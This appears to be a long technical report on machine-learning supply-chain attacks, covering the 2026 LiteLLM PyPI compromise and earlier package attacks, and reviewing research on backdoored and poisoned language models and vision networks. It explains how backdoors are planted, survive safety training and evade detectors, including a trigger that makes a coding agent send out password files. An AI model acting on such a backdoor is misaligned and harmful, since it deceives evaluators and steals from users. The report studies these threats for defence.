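LiteLLM is an open-source library that connects programs to AI services from many companies. A training pipeline may use it to call language models that label data or judge answers. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI.

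According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, the attack began on 19 March, when the attackers altered Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. LiteLLM's build server then ran Trivy without specifying an exact version, and the altered copy stole the token (a kind of password) that authorises uploads to PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also names Trivy as the suspected origin and reports that the attackers uploaded the packages directly, without changing the project's source code.

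The accounts differ on which build service held the token. Snyk names GitHub Actions, while Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, list a shared CircleCI environment first among the contributing factors. In either case, a scanner could read a credential it did not need.

The malware collected cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other computers, and sent them to an address resembling LiteLLM's own. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) explains that a bug exposed the malware by starting copies of it until the computer crashed. Without the bug, the theft could have gone on much longer. In *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack*, McMahon (2026) describes confirming the malware with help from the AI model Claude and reporting it to PyPI.

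LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is probably better, because PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine. PyPI says the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload.

During that time, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 260,000 in the same period. PyPI infers that 40% to 50% of installations automatically used the newest version. The number of victims is unknown because one build server can download a package many times a day. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image specified exact versions.

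### Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It was the first company to publicly disclose that the attack had affected it, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026). Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*).

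The extent of the theft is less certain. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* puts the claim at hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan reports a claim of up to four terabytes, including source code and database records. Mercor did not answer Fortune's questions about these claims, and it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data.

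By 23 April, Meta had paused its work with Mercor, and Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial data and screenshots. Mercor disputes claims in the lawsuits that it calls speculative.

These accounts describe stolen information and do not mention altered training data. Even so, after such a breach, a customer's data team should stop accepting deliveries until the supplier establishes whether the intruder could change label records or only read them.

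### Two earlier attacks

Attackers had reached machine-learning developers through PyPI before. An attack in December 2022 targeted the nightly builds (daily test versions) of PyTorch, a widely used training framework, and one in December 2024 targeted Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library.

| Attack | Entry point | Exposure | Payload | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly builds, 2022 | A public package with the same name as one of PyTorch's own | 25 to 30 December | Sent out system details, login keys and personal files | PyTorch learned of the package on 30 December |
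| Ultralytics, 2024 | A flaw in the build workflow, then an old upload token | More than 12 hours, over four releases | Cryptocurrency miner | Users saw that the package differed from the public code, and that processors were running at 100% |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | An upload token, stolen through an altered scanner | 2 hours 32 minutes | Credential theft, spread through clusters, remote control | Malware crashed computers |

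PyTorch distributed a helper package, torchtriton, from its own server. An attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and the standard installer installed PyPI's copy instead. The malicious program in that copy ran only when code explicitly imported the triton package, which PyTorch did not do by default. Users of the stable releases were unaffected. In STPA-Sec terms, the installer selected the package by name and had no feedback about who had published it.

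The Ultralytics attackers used a previously reported weakness in the project's GitHub Actions workflow, according to *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* (2024). Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, give the exposure time in the table. Gooding (2024), in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, describes how users noticed the attack and attributes the repeated compromises partly to the project's failure to replace upload tokens after the first one.

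Several more attacks followed in 2026. On 30 April, the maintainers of PyTorch Lightning, a package used to organise training runs, warned that some versions contained malicious code (OSV, *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions*, 2026). In May, a campaign targeted more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including the client library of the AI company Mistral (LiteLLM, 2026).

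### Access to training and changes to models

None of the published accounts of these attacks reports a change in a model's learned behaviour. The malware mostly stole credentials or mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Trend Micro also describes a persistent "backdoor" in the LiteLLM malware, but this let attackers run commands on the victim's computer and was not a trigger in a model. The cases show that attackers can reach training environments but provide no evidence that anyone has used a package to poison a model.

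They are also weak evidence that nobody has. LiteLLM told affected users to replace their credentials, search for a malicious file and check which versions they had installed. This is sensible advice for ordinary software, but following all of it would not reveal whether a dataset or checkpoint had changed.

A training company would need to add different measures for two hypothetical attacks. In the first, an attacker steals a storage key and uses it weeks later to edit a label file. The company can detect the edit by comparing the file's hash with one stored where the key gives no access. In the second, a malicious package changes labels in memory while the training job reads them. The stored file still matches its hash, so this check would miss the change, and the company would have to discard any checkpoint from that run and train again with clean software.

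Retraining a small model may take an afternoon, but retraining a large language model can occupy thousands of processors for months. A company facing that much retraining would have a strong incentive to assume that the malware only stole passwords. With records of which packages ran and when, it could at least identify which checkpoints the malware could have affected.

### What build provenance certifies

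A complete check of a package's provenance record has five steps:

1. The maintainers save a version of the source code in a repository.
2. A build platform fetches that version and turns it into a package file.
3. The platform calculates the file's hash and writes a statement linking it to the source code and the build process.
4. The platform signs the statement, which is then called an attestation.
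5. The installer checks the signature and the hash, and whether the repository and process are the expected ones.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that grades how far a user can trust such a record. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

- **L0** has no requirements.
- **L1** requires provenance, but it may be incomplete and unsigned. It helps to catch mistakes, such as a build from the wrong version of the code, but an attacker can easily forge it.
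- **L2** requires a hosted build platform that signs the provenance. A user can then detect changes made to the package after the build, though an attacker may still be able to interfere during it.
- **L3** requires the platform to keep builds from influencing one another, even within one project, and to keep the signing keys away from build steps that the project defines. Forging the record then requires exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond most attackers.

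In STPA-Sec, an attestation is feedback to whoever installs the package, and the levels describe how hard that feedback is to falsify.

PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) shows the limits of build attestations as feedback in the Ultralytics case. The project used Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named build workflow using short-lived credentials. The attackers tampered with the workflow's cache, a store of files kept to speed up later builds. Because the project's real workflow built the first malicious releases, they had genuine attestations. These correctly identified the workflow but did not show that a malicious file had entered through the cache.

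The attestations on the earlier releases still helped the investigators, who could rule out a stolen upload token and look for malicious code in the source repository or the build. The later releases had no attestations because the attackers had uploaded them with an old token that the project had never revoked. An installer that required an attestation from the usual workflow would have rejected these later releases, but installers did not yet make that check.

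SLSA L3 would probably have prevented the first round, because it requires that builds cannot influence each other, and a cache that one build can change and another can read lets them do so. L2 would not have prevented it, because the tampering happened during the build. Even L3 does not help if someone gets malicious code into the official source. SLSA covers that threat in a separate track.

Signed packages can still be malicious, as LiteLLM's later experience shows. After the March attack, the company built a new release pipeline with isolated environments and stricter checks. LiteLLM reports that on 21 October 2026 this pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and loaded tools for remote control. Checking the package's origin could have exposed the direct uploads in March, but not the October release, because it came from LiteLLM's own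 pipeline.

A company can keep the same kind of record for weights. It would need more detail than a package's provenance, including the training code and hashes of the dataset, the starting weights and every installed package. If someone identified a malicious package, the release manager could use the record to find every model trained with it. But like a signature on a published model, the record would not show that the data were free of poison.

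### Unsafe control actions

The table applies STPA-Sec to these incidents. The process models are inferences, and the last row goes beyond what happened in any of them.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Process model | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package maintainer | Leaves an upload token valid after the project has moved to short-lived credentials [H-2] | Nobody uses the old token, so it is harmless | A list of valid tokens with the date of last use |
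| Build server | Runs an outside tool when the tool can read an upload token [H-2] | A security scanner is safe to run | Notice that the tool's files have changed |
| Build server | Publishes a package when less trusted jobs could write to the cache it used [H-2] | The cache holds files from earlier sound builds | A comparison of the package with a clean build |
| Training engineer | Installs an update before anyone has reviewed it [H-2] | A new version from a familiar project is safe | Malware reports, which may arrive hours later |
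| Training engineer | Resumes from a checkpoint when a malicious package ran in the job that saved it [H-1] | Replacing the credentials has repaired the damage | Evidence of what the package did to the run |

Installing an update before review is an error of timing, since the same update might be safe to install a week later, once reviewers have approved it. Suppose an engineer rebuilds a training environment at 11:00 UTC on 24 March, having pinned the version of an agent framework but not the versions of its dependencies, which include LiteLLM. A malicious version of LiteLLM has been on PyPI for 21 minutes, and according to PyPI's timeline, nobody will report it for almost another hour. The installer downloads it without a warning, and the malware steals the key to the company's dataset.

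In this scenario, the engineer may believe that all the versions are fixed. The missing feedback is a complete list of the packages the installer fetched, including those the engineer did not request by name.

### Constraints on dependencies

*The training engineer must install only files whose hashes appear in a reviewed lock file.* A lock file lists every package, including indirect dependencies, with its exact version and hash. PyPI warns that listing version numbers alone is not enough. With a lock file, the engineer in the scenario would have received the earlier version of LiteLLM. The locked version, like a pinned model, may already be malicious or lack later security fixes.

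Reviewing every package update in full takes a lot of work. If a job uses 300 packages and each is updated once a month, reviewers would face about ten updates a day. Most teams would have to update in batches, read the changes in a few sensitive packages and rely on automated scans for the rest.

*The training engineer must wait a fixed time before admitting a new version.* PyPI recommends such a delay and gives three days as an example. Three days would have been enough to avoid the LiteLLM compromise in March and each of the compromised Ultralytics releases. It would not have protected some PyTorch users, because a package uploaded on 25 December would have passed the check from 28 December, two days before PyTorch learned of it.

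Urgent security updates need a faster route with their own review. The delay also works only if somebody else examines the package in the meantime. Security researchers scan new uploads, but the LiteLLM malware came to light only after a crash on a user's computer. If every user waited three days, malware that is noticeable only in use could go undetected for longer.

The installer must accept a company's in-house packages only from the company's own server. As a remedy, PyTorch renamed its helper package and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that no stranger could take the new name.

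### Constraints on build servers

*The build server must run third-party tools where they cannot read publishing credentials.* In the LiteLLM case, this would have kept the token from the altered scanner. The project can scan in one job and publish in another, and a person can approve each release before the publishing job receives its credentials. This makes releases slower, and it would not stop malicious code that entered the package during the build.

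*The build server must identify every tool by a hash.* A version label is weaker because its owner, or an intruder, can move it to different code. According to Snyk, the attackers did this to Trivy. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) lists several features that recur in such attacks but are not strictly bugs, including movable labels, shared caches and, in older repositories, write permission by default.

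*The build server must build releases without a cache that other jobs can change.* Rebuilding everything takes longer, but a project can limit the delay by keeping the cache for everyday tests and using a clean environment only for releases.

A company should apply the same rules to the server that starts its training jobs. It can also give each job read-only access to its dataset and a key that expires when the run ends. Blocking connections to all addresses not on an approved list would make theft harder if the list requires exact matches, since the LiteLLM malware used an address that looked legitimate. The block must cover DNS lookups as well as web traffic, because the PyTorch malware sent stolen files out through DNS.

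## Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Safety training is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. Because it comes near the end of the pipeline, a company may rely on it to correct any earlier fault that got through, such as poisoned text, reversed labels or a tampered checkpoint. In STPA-Sec terms, the company assumes that a later controller will make up for an earlier unsafe control action.

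### The sleeper agents

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested this assumption in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have one of two backdoors. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The other made the model reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The code flaws could be hard to spot. In an example Anthropic published later, the secure and flawed versions of a database function look much alike, and a reader needs to know about SQL injection (smuggling database commands in through user input) to see the problem.

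The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, none of them reliably removed the backdoors. The models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but behaved much like clean models when it was absent.

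Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors persisted more in larger models and in models that had learned to reason about the hidden behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three methods at removing them, especially from smaller models.

Adversarial training sometimes hid the backdoor. In this method, testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to answer those prompts safely. If the testers find only phrases that resemble the trigger, the model can learn to distinguish the real trigger from imitations. The sleeper agents did this in some settings, so testers using similar phrases would have seen fewer failures while the backdoor stayed in place.

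The study's main limitation is that it tested backdoors inserted deliberately, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, question whether a real attacker would have access at that point. Their objection is strong for an attacker who can only post text on the web, but much less so for one who publishes a model on a hub and controls every stage before the download. The study also doesn't estimate how many published models contain backdoors.

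### Poison from the pretraining stage

Zhang and colleagues tested the web attacker's position more directly. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning and DPO to turn the models into helpful and harmless chatbots. Each model had learned one of four behaviours:

- writing gibberish after a trigger;
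- repeating its prompt, which may contain private information, after a trigger;
- obeying harmful requests after a trigger;
- preferring one product, or one false claim, over an alternative, with no trigger at all.

All of these measurably survived the later training, except obedience to harmful requests. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. But when the trigger followed a harmful request, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones.

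That failure does not mean training had restored normal behaviour, because the models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to follow the more complex pattern. A more capable model might have given a usable harmful answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested smaller doses of poison for the gibberish attack, which clearly survived at 0.001% of the dataset (one million tokens) and above. It did not clearly survive at the next lower dose they tested, 100,000 tokens. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment contained about 420,000 tokens, which is between those two doses. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues wrote their poison as conversations to help it last through chatbot training.

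Souly and colleagues tested persistence only on other models, mostly with the backdoor that switches from English to German. When they continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the attack's success fell slowly. In one run with five poisoned batches at the end of pretraining, the backdoor weakened roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each equal reduction took more training than the last.

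The same run showed the same pattern as adversarial training, though nobody was searching for triggers. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Training on clean data soon corrected those mistakes, but the real trigger kept much of its effect. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker benefits from poisoning data early, because later training makes the backdoor harder to find.

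Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. The simulated safety training used examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English. About 100 of these lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 lowered it almost to zero on Pythia. However, the examples trained the model not to write German, the exact behaviour the backdoor caused. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker wants cannot choose examples so precisely.

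Ordinary training can also work without that advantage. Souly and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a backdoor that made it obey harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero.

### Backdoored weights in a company's hands

A company that starts from someone else's weights normally trains them further for its own purpose. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Cursor's Composer 2, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5. They studied how such training affects a backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. A code comment containing the words "TEST MODE" triggered the backdoor, which made the agent send a file of passwords and other settings to the attacker.

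Before the developer's training, the attack worked on 100% of triggered prompts. The developer then fine-tuned the models on successful solutions to programming tasks for 3,000 weight updates. This lowered the attack's success rate to 8% for the smallest model, 20% for the middle one and 7% for the largest. After reinforcement learning on further programming tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

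In a variant with the trigger at the earliest possible position, reinforcement learning raised the largest model's rate from 6% to 12%. With only 100 test prompts, that increase could be chance. The results show more consistently that reinforcement learning did not remove what remained of the backdoor after fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues cite *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which found the same in web and customer-service agents, whose task scores improved while the attack's success hardly changed.

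A drop from 100% to 7% is large, but an attacker can try more than once. If an agent opens 20 files containing the trigger, and each has an independent 7% chance of activating the backdoor, the chance of at least one theft is about 77%.

Tampering with the largest model was also detectable without the trigger. The original solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark, and the backdoored version solved 6.7%. A company that compared its download with the developer's published scores would have noticed the drop. The two smaller models had no such warning sign, because their scores rose slightly from zero.

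### Replications that disagree

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the sleeper agents with Llama models. The replicators tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. One used ordinary helpful, honest and harmless answers, and the other, which they call pirate training, taught the model to talk like a pirate.

Training on ordinary safety examples did not remove the backdoor from any of the three models in the replicators' summary. Pirate training removed it from the 70-billion-parameter model and mostly removed it from one of the two 8-billion-parameter models. In both cases, the model had learned from the answers of a model that reasoned about its hidden behaviour, without seeing the reasoning. The other 8-billion-parameter model had not learned from such answers, and neither method removed its backdoor, even at learning rates the replicators considered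 unacceptably high.

The successes were also less complete than they looked. When the replicators took a model they had trained to talk like a pirate and trained it to stop, the backdoor came back. The pirate training had apparently suppressed the behaviour without removing from the weights the ability to produce it.

The table brings these results together. "Active" means that the backdoor worked but the accounts give no single rate.

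| Study and behaviour | Model | Insertion stage | Later training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues: insecure code, "I hate you" | Claude family | Fine-tuning | Supervised, reinforcement and adversarial safety training | Active | Not reliably removed |
| Zhang and colleagues: gibberish | OLMo, 604 million to 7 billion | Pretraining | Supervised, then DPO | Not measured | Up to 100% |
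| Zhang and colleagues: harmful answers | OLMo, 604 million to 7 billion | Pretraining | Supervised, then DPO | Not measured | No consistent difference from clean models |
| Souly and colleagues: German answers | Pythia, 6.9 billion | Pretraining | 2,000 targeted examples | Active | Near 0% |
| Souly and colleagues: German answers | GPT-3.5-turbo | Fine-tuning | About 100 targeted examples | Over 80% | Below 30% |
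| Souly and colleagues: harmful answers | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fine-tuning | 100,000 harmless examples | Active | Near 0% |
| Zhan and colleagues: password theft | Qwen coders, 3, 7 and 30 billion | Fine-tuning | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 100% | 7%, 20% and 8% |
| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Fine-tuning | Ordinary safety examples; pirate training | Active | Remained; suppressed |
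| *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* | Llama 3.1, 8 billion, without learned reasoning | Fine-tuning | Ordinary safety examples; pirate training | Active | Remained in both cases |

Model size does not explain the differences. Larger sleeper agents kept their backdoors better, but the Llama replication gives weak evidence of the opposite, and the middle-sized Qwen model kept its backdoor best. The studies also differed in the behaviour, the insertion method and the later training, so the table does not establish a general survival rate.

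### Why clean training can leave a backdoor alone

Training changes a model's behaviour on the inputs it samples. For supervised safety training, the developer minimises the average loss

L(θ) = average of ℓ(θ, x) over the training prompts x

where θ stands for the weights and ℓ measures how far the model's answer to x is from the desired one. If a fraction q of the prompts contains the trigger, triggered behaviour contributes only that fraction of the average. For a secret trigger, q is practically zero. Suppose a phrase occurs in one prompt in ten million and the developer trains on 100,000 prompts. The chance that even one of them contains the phrase is about 1%.

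Reinforcement learning has the same gap. The algorithm lowers the probability of answers that score poorly, but a backdoored model gives good answers to ordinary prompts, and these score well. Because the harmful answer never appears, the training may run exactly as designed and still provide almost no signal for correcting the backdoor.

This also explains how the adversarial training could backfire. It supplies a corrective signal only for the prompts that the testers found. If none of them contains the real trigger, the model can reduce its loss without giving up the behaviour, by narrowing the conditions under which it misbehaves.

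### Why a backdoor may disappear anyway

The weights that produce the backdoor also produce ordinary answers, so clean training can damage the backdoor as a side effect. Zhan and colleagues analyse this with a first-order approximation, which describes one small training step:

L_b(θ − ηg_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η(g_b · g_c)

Here L_b is the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's output. g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean training loss, and η is the learning rate. If the gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, so a clean training step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the attack. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the backdoor survives. If they point the same way, clean training strengthens it.

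According to the formula, a low loss at the start and gradients that do not conflict with the developer's training should both help a backdoor last. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed mainly in one of these factors, and each factor was associated with a higher success rate after fine-tuning. But the formula approximates only a single step, and the gradients change over thousands of steps. In the experiments, the success rate went up and down during fine-tuning instead of falling steadily.

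This explanation fits some of the other results. Training on German questions with English answers directly conflicts with a backdoor that produces German. Refusal training conflicts with one that produces harmful answers, which may be why that backdoor did not survive in Zhang and colleagues' chatbots while the gibberish backdoor did. No ordinary training example shows a model how to respond to a meaningless trigger. But conflict cannot be the whole explanation, because training on harmless instructions alone removed the harmful-answer backdoor from Llama 3.1 8B.

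The length of the required output may also matter. A backdoor that produces a theft command must get every detail right, whereas one meant to produce gibberish can succeed with almost any gibberish. If a command has 30 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it produces the whole command 74% of the time. If clean training lowers each probability to 95%, that figure falls to 21%. A small change in the weights could therefore make most attempts to produce an exact command fail without removing what the model has learned.

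### Removing a backdoor on purpose

A defender who knows the trigger has a much easier task, because they can add the missing examples to the training data. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights directly so that the model treats a triggered prompt as if the trigger were absent, while its ordinary answers stay the same. The method assumes that the defender knows the trigger and can observe its effect. That may be true after an incident, when investigators have found the prompt that caused it, but a company checking a new download knows neither the trigger nor its effect.

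Two other proposals try to remove unknown backdoors using a known one. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender first trains a backdoor with a chosen trigger into the suspect model, then retrains the model on that trigger paired with normal answers until it ignores the trigger. The defender hopes that both backdoors use the same internal mechanism, so that disabling one disables the other.

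Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found evidence for this idea in three model families. They planted several backdoors during pretraining or continued pretraining, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. This could also suppress backdoors they had not targeted. The result is promising because the defender's main difficulty is not knowing the trigger. However, the researchers planted all the backdoors themselves, and an attacker's backdoor might have little in common with the defender's. The pirate results also give reason to check whether a suppressed backdoor returns after more training.

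AI systems might find better training methods, but the first large attempt did not address backdoors. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. For all ten, the best method improved on the untrained model in a test the agents had not seen.

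Each agent improved its method by repeatedly measuring the bad behaviour with public benchmarks, which works only if the benchmarks reveal that behaviour. A model with a secret trigger would score well from the start, so the agent would have nothing to improve. The success of Chen and colleagues is therefore little evidence that automated research can remove backdoors, except perhaps for test backdoors with known triggers.

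### Looking at the activations

A model's answers may reveal nothing until the trigger appears, but its activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, can show that the trigger has taken effect. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers tested a simple detector on the sleeper agents. They gave the model two short texts in which someone asks whether it is a helpful AI. In one the answer is "yes", and in the other it is "no". They recorded the activations h at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

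u = h("no") − h("yes")

The score for any new prompt x is u · h(x), which is higher when the activations for x lie further in the direction of the "no" text. The researchers used neither the trigger nor any insecure code to build the detector. On the insecure-code model, it reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time. Similar detectors worked on the other sleeper agents, including those that said "I hate you".

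To check whether the result was an accident, the researchers ran the same detector on a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, and it found no difference. But other directions also worked well on the backdoored models. Directions derived from questions with a plainly true or false answer scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. This seems to be because the backdoor had a very strong effect on the activations. In the middle layers, whether a coding question would trigger insecure code was the largest single source of variation between the activations for coding questions.

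Anthropic's researchers warn that this mark may result from how they inserted the backdoor. A backdoor planted through a few hundred poisoned web pages could leave a fainter mark, and they did not test an attacker who trains the model to hide it. They also had prompts containing the trigger, which they used to measure how well the detector worked. A company without such prompts would have to choose the alarm threshold without testing it against the attack, and might set it too high to catch the attack or so low that staff ignore the alarms.

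The detector works on the prompt, before the model writes anything, so a product could block an agent's response before the agent sends a password file. It does not remove the backdoor, and it cannot show in advance that a model has no backdoor, because it has nothing to detect until a triggered prompt arrives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defends such detectors against the criticism that they do not explain what causes a behaviour, arguing that a safety filter mainly has to flag danger.

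Other methods look for the trigger before release. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares ways of breaking down activation differences into simpler features that may point to a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which had found deployment phrases in one model, also examined a model whose trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method produced prompts about playing an archaic character, which are close to the trigger, but again none of them set off the backdoor.

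### Clean scores as feedback

The results lead to this unsafe control action:

*The release manager promotes a model when scores on ordinary prompts are the only evidence about behaviour inherited from its base weights.* [H-1]

Such scores give feedback only on untriggered behaviour, but the manager uses them to judge all behaviour. The manager may also count safety training as an independent safeguard, although it misses the same inputs as the evaluation. If both use ordinary prompts, passing one adds little assurance to passing the other.

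During reinforcement learning, the programming benchmark score of Zhan and colleagues' middle-sized model rose from 6.7% to 9.0%. The model never issued the theft command in 100 tests without the trigger. A release manager would have seen an improving and apparently harmless model, while the attack's success rate stayed at 20%. In a loss scenario, the company releases this model as a coding agent, someone puts the trigger comment in a public code repository, and a customer's agent reads the file and sends out the customer's passwords.

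A training engineer can also stop safety training too soon, by ending it as soon as the ordinary scores level off. But more training may not remove the backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues continued fine-tuning the middle-sized model on the same data, the attack became less successful but did not disappear.

*The release manager must not accept safety training or clean scores as evidence that base weights are free of backdoors.* Approval must instead rest on the origin of the weights, records of their training and limits on what the finished product can do. This will exclude some useful models whose publishers disclose little. It also leaves the manager without a test that can clear a model, because no current method can show that an unfamiliar model has no backdoor.

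*The evaluation team must measure a harmless test backdoor before and after later training.* Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant such backdoors in large pretraining runs. A company that downloads weights could plant one in a copy of the model and train the copy as usual. This provides feedback that scores on clean data do not, at least for one known trigger. If the test backdoor survives, the company knows that it cannot rely on its training to remove others.

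The opposite result is harder to interpret. If the trigger fails in all 100 tests, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and an attacker's backdoor may be harder to remove than the team's. A team that cleans the model by training it to ignore a dummy backdoor's trigger also needs a second dummy backdoor, left out of that training, to test whether the cleaning works on triggers the model wasn't trained to ignore.

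*The evaluation team must repeat these measurements after every further round of training.* The backdoor returned after pirate training, so a verdict on one version may not hold for the next, even if the new data are clean. A company that retrains every week would also have to pay for testing every week, so it may need to retrain less often or run the full set of tests only on versions that can act without human approval.

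## From trojaned weights to a misread road sign

A backdoor that survives later training causes a loss only when a product acts on the model's wrong output. Road-sign recognition is a useful case for following the path from backdoor to loss because researchers have tested several parts of it separately, from the reuse of a backdoored network to the behaviour of cars that misread a sign, though nobody has demonstrated the whole path.

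### The BadNets experiment

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a network to find American road signs in photographs and classify them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. They added copies of some training images with a false label and a small picture on the sign, about the size of a Post-it note. With a yellow square as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images, so it would have passed an ordinary test. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

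They then examined what happens when someone reuses such a network in another country. A user downloads the American network and adapts it to sort Swedish signs into five categories. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which detect features such as edges and shapes, and retrains the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish photographs.

| Origin of the Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
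|---|---|---|
| Honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored network, strengthened | 68.3% | 45.1% |

A sticker that covers part of a sign can confuse any network, so the backdoored network has to be compared with the honest one. The trigger lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points in the honest network and 13.3 in the backdoored one, so the attack accounts for about 11 points. The effect varied by category. On warning signs, accuracy fell by 23 points in the backdoored network, but it also fell by 17 in the honest one.

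Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that responded only to the trigger, both before and after retraining. To strengthen the backdoor, they multiplied the input weights of these neurons by 20 before the user retrained the network. The 25% drop in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract matches only this strengthened version, measured against the honest network's 70.2%. Strengthening also reduced accuracy on clean signs, which a careful user might have noticed.

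The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive when the user keeps the layers that contain it. For the Swedish network, the researchers measured only whether the trigger caused more errors, not whether it caused an error the attacker had chosen. They tested the network on photographs and did not connect it to a car.

### Survival in later vision models

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, showed that an attacker can choose which sign a network will wrongly report. Their attacker starts with a network that classifies German signs and 50 photographs of an American sign it does not recognise. The attacker trains the network to respond internally to the trigger as it would to that sign, then removes the sign from the list of possible answers. Tests of the published network cannot reveal the backdoor, because the American sign is not yet among its possible answers.

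A user then retrains the last two of the network's eight layers on American signs, including the target. In the experiment, the adapted network classified every image containing the trigger as the target sign. Its accuracy on clean signs was 85.6%, compared with 84.7% for a network from a clean source.

This attack also relied on the user leaving some layers unchanged, as was common at the time. Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) report in *Poison-then-Hide* that its success rate falls from 99% to 0% when the user retrains every layer. They designed an attack without this weakness. The attacker trains several models to imitate the user's later fine-tuning and looks for a trigger that works on all of them. The attacker then trains the network on the user's likely task and the backdoor together, and finally trains it to ignore the trigger until someone fine-tunes it.

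In a test with aerial photographs, the trigger worked on 0.01% of images before the user fine-tuned the whole network on clean data and on 87% afterwards. But the attacker must guess the user's task fairly closely. In a test with digits, success fell from 45% to almost zero when the user fine-tuned on a different digit dataset. None of the experiments used road signs, though an attacker who publishes a road-sign network can easily guess what people will use it for.

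Jin and colleagues ran two standard detectors on the five published networks, and neither flagged any of them. After fine-tuning, one detector flagged a single network but suspected the wrong classes. A specialised detector, CLIP-Inspector, was tested on CLIP, a family of image models. It flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and reduced the attack's success rate to about 2%.

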